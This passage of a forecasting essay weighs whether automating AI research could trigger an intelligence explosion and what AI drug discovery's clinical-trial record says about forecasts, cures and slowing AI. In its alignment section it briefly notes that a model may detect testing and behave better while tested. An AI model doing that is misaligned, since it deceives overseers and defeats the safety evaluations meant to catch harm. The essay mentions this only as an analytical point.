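A company can get a lot of help from AI without an intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition for one in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research, and software improved while the number of chips stayed fixed.

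If engineers make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more effort than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Eth and Davidson express this with a number $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose efficiency has just doubled. The next doubling then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last one did, but the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

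$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. If $r$ is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it's below 1, progress slows down. The results are very sensitive to $r$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |
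| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2.0 | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With $r$ at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years. That is impossible, so progress would have to reach some other limit first.

Eth and Davidson leaned towards an $r$ above 1, based on how quickly software had improved in areas such as image recognition. The data are rough, and a small error could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Also, $r$ can fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

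Drug research went through decades of diminishing returns, a pattern known as Eroom's law, and ideas may get harder to find in AI research too. But an approved drug didn't double the industry's research workforce, whereas better AI could add to the workforce that improves it further.

### Can a shortage of compute stop it?

The most serious objection to the model is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Without enough computing power, even a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

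Suppose labour $L$ and compute $C$ both start at 1, and research output is their harmonic mean:

$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{C}}.$$

With 1,000 times as much labour and no more compute, output becomes $2/(0.001 + 1) \approx 1.998$. Even infinite labour would only double it. In this model labour and compute are complements, like the laboratory work and the clinical trials behind a new drug. Speeding up one eventually helps very little, because the other then takes up nearly all the time.

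Another common assumption is that output is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{L \times C}$. The same 1,000-fold increase in labour would then raise output about 32-fold. So the argument about compute is largely about which formula is more accurate.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on spending at four AI companies to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They found that the two replaced each other easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in a version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. So this evidence doesn't favour either side.

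#### Working backwards from METR's result

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the geometric mean to estimate how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers. (She works at METR but had no part in its Anthropic assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.) AI capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and growth from compute stayed the same, software progress would have to triple for total growth to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

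If compute for experiments is fixed, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because months of faster progress have used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If AI's help keeps increasing as models improve, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

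The agreement between ten and 12 is limited evidence for either figure. Programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them. The estimate of ten also depends on the formula, on the assumption that AI caused nearly all the acceleration, and on METR's speed-up figure of 2.0. If the true speed-up were 1.4, the figure METR got with every developer included, software progress would need to be only 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 3.2 times as much labour.

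Under the harmonic mean, no amount of labour could triple software progress while compute for experiments stayed fixed. If Cotra is right that software progress has nearly tripled because of AI, that version of the bottleneck must be too strict. But this conclusion depends on AI having caused the increase, and companies have also been buying more chips, which gives researchers more compute for experiments.

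#### Using less compute

AI can also reduce the compute that research needs. It can find a bug before a large run begins, stop a failing experiment early, or work out which ideas are worth testing. More efficient software also lets each experiment run on less compute.

If AI finds a way to get the same information from a tenth of the compute, the effect is the same as having ten times as many chips. In the harmonic mean, $C$ becomes 10, and 1,000 times as much labour then gives

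$$Y = \frac{2}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 19.8,$$

almost ten times the output with the original compute needs. McCandlish's figure for Claude offers some support. He included models that had advanced the frontier among those that took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and he said many took far fewer. A lab can therefore make a better model without always making a much larger run. But he was describing the final training runs and not the thousands of experiments that came before them.

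These savings must have a limit, because some methods work well in small models but fail in large ones, and researchers can discover that only by training a large one. But this limit is much weaker than the one in drug development, where biomarkers are the closest equivalent to small models and each takes years of patient data to validate. A compute bottleneck would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but it's unlikely to limit the total gain to a factor of two.

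### Where AI research does resemble drug research

AI researchers choose ideas by their scores on benchmarks and other quick tests, much as drug companies choose molecules by laboratory assays, and in both cases the score is only a proxy. A model can become excellent at well-specified tasks without becoming equally good at a vague assignment that takes months and involves other people. METR's estimate of a doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, and nobody has a comparable figure for other kinds of work.

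The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest review of public models, includes the warning in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Shaywitz describes a principle from research on medical AI, which is to test a tool with the people, information and constraints it will meet in use. The principle seems right here too, but such tests are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, so they remove some of AI research's advantage over drug research.

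The proxies are still better than most in medicine. A company can release a model, learn within weeks whether customers find it useful, and then correct its tests, while drug developers might get one such correction in a decade.

#### Large training runs

The largest training runs are AI's closest equivalent to a Phase III trial. They take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, and companies can't afford many. Suppose a new model takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI made the research instant and nothing else changed, developing a model would be twice as fast. Instant drug discovery would make drug development 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, so the limits look similar.

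But the training time isn't fixed. More efficient software can shorten the run, and a company can improve an existing model through reinforcement learning without repeating the pretraining. Even if large runs limited AI companies to a new generation every three months, they would produce 40 generations in the ten years it takes to get one drug through clinical development.

#### Alignment

Alignment is the part of AI research that most resembles a clinical trial. A model is aligned if it reliably does what people intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers can test this before release, but the situations that matter most may arise only in use, when a model has real power and the opportunity to misuse it.

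Drug companies face the same difficulty with rare side effects. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of ten million, a developer that tests it on a million tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong ($e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$). If customers then give it a billion tasks, it will cause about 100 disasters. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

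Slow alignment tests need not slow AI down, though. The law bars a drug company from selling a new drug until it has finished its trials, so trials limit how fast new drugs appear. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, even if it hasn't finished testing the model's alignment. Incomplete testing would therefore mainly make rapid progress less safe.

Some AI leaders want to change this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record partly to argue for shared safety standards. He proposed that companies agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but objects that a limit based on loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Any such agreement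 would add something like a clinical trial to AI development. Progress would then depend much more on slow tests, and the drug record would become a better guide to its pace.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect AI's record in medicine to be fairly typical. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Better methods can arrive quickly, but people and institutions take time to change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factories around electric power.

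They also doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into usefulness. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there need evidence from careful real-world use.

AI drug discovery fits this account well. The methods have improved greatly, most of all with AlphaFold, but companies are still waiting for the trials that would show whether patients benefit.

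The opposing view is that medicine is about the least representative field. It combines poorly understood biology, diseases that progress slowly, high costs and strict regulation. Hardly any of this applies to a company that improves its own software on its own computers. Such a company doesn't have to persuade hospitals or wait for a regulator. At Anthropic, engineers adopted AI quickly enough that Claude was writing most of the company's code within a few years.

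The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they are largely about different stages. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence is about products and adoption, while the case for an intelligence explosion is about methods. AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and factories take decades to make full use of it. On the available evidence, the drug record is a good guide to how long AI's discoveries will take to reach patients, but a poor guide to how fast AI companies can improve their models.

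The views do conflict over whether AI can keep improving without much contact with the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to limit both how fast AI becomes capable at practical work and how fast people adopt it. If they're right, a lab that automated its research would soon make models that kept improving on its own tests but got hardly any better at running a business or choosing a drug target. Drug companies have already had that experience with better ligands. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic doesn't show whether AI labs are heading the same way, because it covers tasks that a lab can check for itself.

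## How far should the record move a forecast?

The record should make a forecaster much more doubtful that most diseases will be cured by the mid-2030s. It should make them slightly more doubtful that AI will automate laboratory science, and hardly more doubtful that it will automate AI research. Trial results contribute less to these doubts than one might expect, because there are few of them and they reflect old software.

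### What are four successes in ten worth?

Suppose AI either changes nothing, so that AI-discovered drugs pass Phase II at the industry rate of 29%, or doubles the rate to 58%. In BCG's count, four out of ten passed. The chance of exactly that result is

$$\binom{10}{4}(0.29)^4(0.71)^6 \approx 0.190 \quad\text{or}\quad \binom{10}{4}(0.58)^4(0.42)^6 \approx 0.130.$$

Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, about 1.5 to 1 in favour of no change. A forecaster multiplies their odds of no change by this ratio. Someone who gave doubling a 50% chance before the BCG count should lower it to 41%, and someone who gave it 80% should lower it to 73%, so the two should still disagree.

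If 40 drugs in 100 had passed, the success rate would be the same, but the likelihood ratio would be about 44 to 1 in favor of no change over doubling, and a 50% belief in doubling would fall to 2%. AI could still have helped by a smaller amount. Those results would favor a rise from 29% to 40% over no change by about 16 to 1. With only ten drugs, that ratio is 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

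The answer also depends on the ordinary success rate, and a fair baseline could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%.

| Ordinary Phase II rate | Doubled rate | What 4 in 10 favours | A 50% belief in doubling becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | Doubling, by 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 29% | 58% | No change, by 1.5 to 1 | 41% |
| 39.5% | 79% | No change, by 36 to 1 | 3% |

The last row is so lopsided because a 79% success rate in Phase II would be extraordinarily high, and the results from even ten drugs are enough to make that rate unlikely.

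The IQVIA Institute found that AI programmes did about as well as others in Phase II. This finding probably deserves more weight than the BCG count, but the published summary doesn't give the number of programmes. If, for example, 6 of 20 passed, that result would be 24 times as likely at the 29% baseline success rate as at double that rate. So AI probably didn't double the Phase II success rate of the drugs tested so far, but it may well have improved it modestly.

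### Technology lag

Technology lag is the time between using an AI method to find a drug and getting the result of the trial that tests it. A drug approved today would have started as a project around 2010, based on the typical durations in ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024).

A Phase II result comes sooner but still takes years. Insilico announced in February 2021 that it had chosen rentosertib, and it published Phase IIa results in 2025. Most AI-discovered drugs whose results are now coming out were found with methods from about 2015 to 2021. The ten in the BCG count had finished Phase II by the end of 2023, so AlphaFold2, whose accuracy was demonstrated in late 2020, almost certainly came too late to help find them.

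How much can old drugs reveal about new methods? Suppose that if the methods of 2026 do double Phase II success, there is a 20% chance that the older methods did too. (Suppose also that if the new methods don't, the old ones didn't either.) The chance of seeing four passes in ten, given that the 2026 methods work, is then

$$0.2 \times 0.130 + 0.8 \times 0.190 \approx 0.178,$$

compared with 0.190 if they don't. A 50% belief in the new methods falls only to 48%. Even 40 passes in 100 would lower it only to 45%, and no number of failures among the old drugs could push it below 44%.

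The 20% is a guess, and much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about this number. Someone who thinks drugs fail because nobody understands the diseases well enough, and that newer models haven't changed this, might put it at 60%. With that estimate, 40 passes in 100 would lower the belief to 29%.

### Can the excuse be renewed forever?

Technology lag is real, but it's also a convenient excuse. In 2032, an optimist could dismiss any bad results by saying they reflect the models of 2026. To rule this out, optimists would have to name a date and a result in advance.

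A reasonable test would cover drugs whose target or molecule AI chose between 2024 and 2026, listed before anyone knows their Phase II results. At rentosertib's pace, most of those that get through Phase I should have Phase II results by the end of 2031. Suppose 20 drugs have results by then, and a pass means moving on to Phase III. Six or fewer passes would favour an unchanged pass rate over a doubled one by at least 24 to 1, again using the 29% baseline. Eleven or more would favour a doubled rate by at least 18 to 1. Seven to ten would not settle the question but would make a moderate improvement more likely.

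The models of 2026 are far better than those of 2018. If that improvement made no difference in Phase II, a forecaster should expect less from the next one, even if the models of 2031 are better still. In the calculation above, this means using a number higher than 20%.

### Reading an announcement

The stage a drug has reached matters more than whether AI discovered it. The table gives the chance of approval for a drug about to enter each stage. It uses the industry's 2006–2015 success rates, with two exceptions. The two AI columns use IQVIA's 75% success rate for Phase I, and the last row uses the 83% approval rate for applications from 2003 to 2011.

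| About to enter | Ordinary drug | AI drug, if AI helps only in Phase I | AI drug, if AI also doubles Phase II success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 10% | 11% | 23% |
| Phase II | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Phase III | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Regulatory review | 83% | 83% | 83% |

A molecule that has only been tested in the laboratory has a lower chance than any of these. BCG's own estimate is more favorable to AI. Santoro reports that BCG gives an AI-designed drug a 9 to 18% chance of reaching the market, against 5 to 10% for an ordinary one, with the whole gain coming from Phase I. The top of BCG's range requires success rates of about 90% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II.

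These are starting points, which a reader should lower for cancer or an unproven target and raise for a target with good genetic evidence. Details of the trial help too. Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, trained a language model on the public descriptions of clinical trials. Its forecasts were closer to the outcome than industry average rates were in 70% of cases. The model had no access to a drug's earlier trial results, so a person who reads those should be able to do better still. (The outcomes were themselves partly estimates, because few databases record whether a trial succeeded.)

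#### What does independent confirmation add?

Say a company announces that its molecule kills cancer cells, and a reader thinks the claim is 60% likely to be right. An outside laboratory then repeats the experiment successfully. If true claims pass such a check 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time, the chance that the claim is right rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93.$$

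But the chance of approval rises only by the same proportion. If the drug can't succeed unless the claim is true, a 5% chance becomes about 8%. By comparison, passing Phase II more than triples a drug's chance of approval, from 15% to 50%.

Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib shows why the first kind of confirmation isn't worth more. As Pearlman recounts, it raised "good" cholesterol by 72% in its pivotal trial, as Pfizer had designed it to do. Any competent laboratory could have confirmed that effect. Yet patients on the drug died at a 58% higher rate than those on placebo, because it also activated an unrelated hormonal pathway.

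### When every paper claims to be useful

*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) measured how far claims exceed evidence in another part of medical AI. It examined 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of patient data, such as a scan and blood tests. The studies usually found that the combined model predicted better than a model using one kind of data, but better predictions help patients only if they lead to better decisions.

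About 22% of the studies tested whether the model could improve decisions, usually by calculation on old data. None tested a model's predictions on patients whose outcomes weren't yet known. Yet 84% of the older studies and an estimated 88% of the newer ones claimed that their model could be clinically useful or would improve care.

These claims carry almost no information about the evidence. Among recent studies that tested neither decisions nor prospective use, 86% made such a claim. Feng's figures imply that the rate among the rest was about 93%. Reading the claim in a recent paper should therefore raise the chance that the researchers tested decisions from 24% to only about 26%.

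The stronger claim that a model *would* improve care was rarer. It appeared in 32% of the studies that had analysed decisions and 7% of the others, so it suggests that the researchers did more work, but not that they measured anyone's care.

Feng also found that weak comparisons make results look better. Suppose researchers combine a scan with blood tests and compare the result only with the scan. They wouldn't notice if the blood tests alone were nearly as good as the combination. In the 78 studies that had tested every data source separately, the average gain from combining them was 0.046 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving the best single source out of the comparison would have raised that gain to 0.108. Among recent studies, 46% included all the comparisons, down from 69% of older ones.

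Most of the models are untested, so this doesn't show that they are useless. The audit also counted phrases as weak as "may support clinical decisions" as claims of usefulness. Its percentages don't carry over to drug announcements, because the models it covered predict patients' outcomes. But readers of those announcements should still look for the strongest test a study ran and mostly ignore the sentence about its potential.

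### When will an AI drug be approved?

Some earlier forecasts have already failed. BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* describes a 2023 survey of 250 drug companies, in which 62% expected the first fully AI-discovered and developed drug to be approved within five years, including 20% who expected it in under two. The 20% were wrong, but the other 42% could still be right if a drug is approved by 2028.

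The same survey predicted that by 2030 over half of newly approved drugs would be "discovered or developed using AI". World Pharma Today's *CPHI Annual Report forecasts a pharmaceutical revolution* words the prediction more broadly, as drugs that use AI in their "development or manufacturing". That is much easier to achieve, because using AI to monitor a factory would count.

Prediction markets were more cautious about the near term. Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* stood at 9% in its final weeks, and no such drug was approved. Raminderpal Singh, a consultant on AI in science, wrote at the start of 2026 that approval was possible in late 2026 or early 2027 but more realistic in 2027 or 2028. In May, Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) took a similar view.

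These forecasts are reasonable if zasocitinib counts, since its application has perhaps a 90% chance of approval. But Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, which runs to the end of 2030, counts a drug only if AI helped create the molecule's structure. Rentosertib would qualify, but a drug for which AI found only the target or a new use would not. Zasocitinib's eligibility could be disputed. If rentosertib has a 40% chance of eventual approval, and a 75% chance of being approved by the end of 2030 if it succeeds, its chance of counting is 30%. Other candidates would add something to that.

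Another Manifold market, *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure*, put the chance of such an approval before 2030 at 55% in December 2025. That is hard to defend, and the chance is probably below 5%. The disease must affect at least a million people and have had no cure, and the treatment must cure more than half of patients without their having to keep taking it. Neither zasocitinib nor rentosertib would qualify even if everything went well, and a drug that isn't already in trials would almost certainly be too late.

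Experts disagree widely about the longer term. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of how much of the 2040 sales of newly approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs. The most optimistic quarter of experts said 50%, and the least optimistic quarter said 10%. Most of these newly approved drugs will enter trials around 2030, so the experts were mainly forecasting the effect of today's methods and those of the next few years.

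Even if AI-discovered drugs made up 50% of sales, that wouldn't necessarily mean AI had made drugs better. They would reach about that share if companies used AI in half of their programmes and those programmes succeeded at the ordinary rate.

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. The optimistic quarter gave this an 81% chance and the pessimistic quarter 30%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has since met that condition. This result favours the optimists' view of AI in mathematics by 2.7 to 1, but it's much weaker evidence about drugs.

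### Three bigger forecasts

The weights below are rough judgements based on the trial results, how long trials take, and how well AI has done in the laboratory. The 50% starting point serves only to make them comparable.

| Forecast | Weight of the drug record | A 50% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for most diseases reach patients by 2036 | 10 to 1 against | 9% |
| AI does most laboratory science by 2036 | 1.5 to 1 against | 40% |
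| AI does most AI research by 2036 | 1.1 to 1 against | 48% |

#### Cures for most diseases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) again wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Trials take so long that most drugs that reach patients by 2036 must already be in trials. Those drugs came from older methods, and there is no sign that they will succeed far more often than usual.

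The number of approvals is another obstacle to the cure forecast. At the recent rate of about 50 a year, the FDA will approve about 500 more new drugs by 2036, and most new drugs treat a disease without curing it. A forecast listed beside Metaculus' *When will the US FDA authorize 1,000 AI/ML-enabled medical devices?* (2023) put approvals in 2035 at only about 70. An industry survey in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggested that new development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, which is far less than the cure forecast needs.

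Trials could become much shorter, as they did for Covid vaccines, but only if regulators accepted far less evidence from patients. Forecasters doubt that regulators will soon let trials even begin without laboratory or animal tests. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application*, the crowd gave a 9% chance that by the end of 2035 the FDA would allow an application based only on computer evidence.

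The record is weaker evidence against the claim that cures will be *possible* by 2036. A very capable AI system could identify the right treatments in 2034 even if trials didn't confirm them until the 2040s.

#### Automated laboratory science

For laboratory science, the record is mixed. AI is good at designing protein binders, and agents have proposed ideas that held up when tested in cells. But AI is much worse at finding ligands for difficult targets, and people still do nearly all the physical work.

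Companies are building self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots run them day and night. Singh wrote that these laboratories had not yet found a validated drug candidate on their own. He also argued that current systems follow set protocols well but lack the creativity to recover when a first hypothesis fails. Robin is a partial exception because it used one round of results to suggest drugs for the next.

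Forecasters expect the written part of science to be automated sooner. Metaculus' question *When will an AI-written paper first get published*, which covers the top 50 scientific journals, had a central estimate of November 2027. A paper only has to pass peer review, which takes months. A laboratory that automated everything except its slowest experiments would still have to wait for them, so broad automation will probably arrive field by field, starting where experiments are quick.

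#### Automated AI research

A forecaster can mostly ignore drug trials when predicting AI research, because there is now direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. That evidence should move the forecast well above the 48% in the table. The drug record is more useful for predicting the effects of faster AI research. A sharp acceleration in 2027 would be a good reason to expect much better models in 2028, but not to expect many more approved medicines before the late 2030s.

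### Would slowing AI delay medicines?

Amodei's September essay called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but it didn't propose halting training. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Primack and Rychlewski report that AI advocates responded that month that slower progress in frontier AI would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski replied that "rhetoric" is "no substitute for results."

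The advocates' argument is sound but limited. If researchers find a drug a year later, patients usually get it a year later. Long trials postpone this loss but don't reduce it. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

How much a slowdown costs depends on how many medicines need the models it delays. For a group of medicines, a rough estimate is

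$$\text{lives lost} = \text{lives saved per year} \times \text{years of delay} \times \text{share that depends on the delayed models}.$$

If the medicines would save 100,000 lives a year, an 18-month slowdown would mean 15,000 more deaths when 10% of the benefit depends on the delayed models, and 90,000 when 60% does. The drug record helps estimate that share, but only for the next decade. Almost every drug that could be approved by 2036 is already in trials or close to them, so the share is probably near zero until then. It could be large in the 2040s, and trials of drugs designed in 2020 can't rule that out.

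A slowdown would also leave existing models in use. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an earlier essay on slowing AI, argued that caution about language models needn't delay medicine, because medical AI mostly uses other kinds of model. The record supports this for the best-tested tools, such as AlphaFold2 and BindCraft. But the commenter conceded that a language model might one day automate medical research, and that exception matters more now that Claude can run a protein design project from a single long prompt.

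In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that regulation and slow, laborious trials will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research won't change this. She compares medicine with housing, where prices have risen despite decades of better building technology because the obstacle is political. But the high failure rate in Phase II suggests that limited knowledge of disease is also a bottleneck, and a smarter model might help with that.

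Still, her argument suggests that shortening trials is a much surer way to get medicines sooner. Cutting a year from the average trial programme would offset a one-year AI slowdown for drugs that depend on frontier models, and would bring every other drug forward by a year. A government could shorten trials without slowing AI, so a slowdown would still make the AI-dependent drugs arrive later than they could have. But someone whose main concern is patients in the next ten years should put trial reform far ahead of faster frontier models.

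The decision also depends on how dangerous those models are, and the drug record is no evidence about that. People who expect AI to transform medicine should think a slowdown would delay large benefits, while those who find the trial results damning should think little would be lost. Amodei is in the first group but wants to slow down anyway, presumably because he thinks the reduction in risk is worth the delay. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still rejected a full stop, partly because of AI's benefits.

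The effect of a slowdown on patients depends heavily on its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that AI companies should pause research as soon as possible. A slowdown of one or two years would probably harm few patients before the late 2030s. A ten-year slowdown could delay a whole generation of medicines, if AI is as good at finding them as its developers expect.
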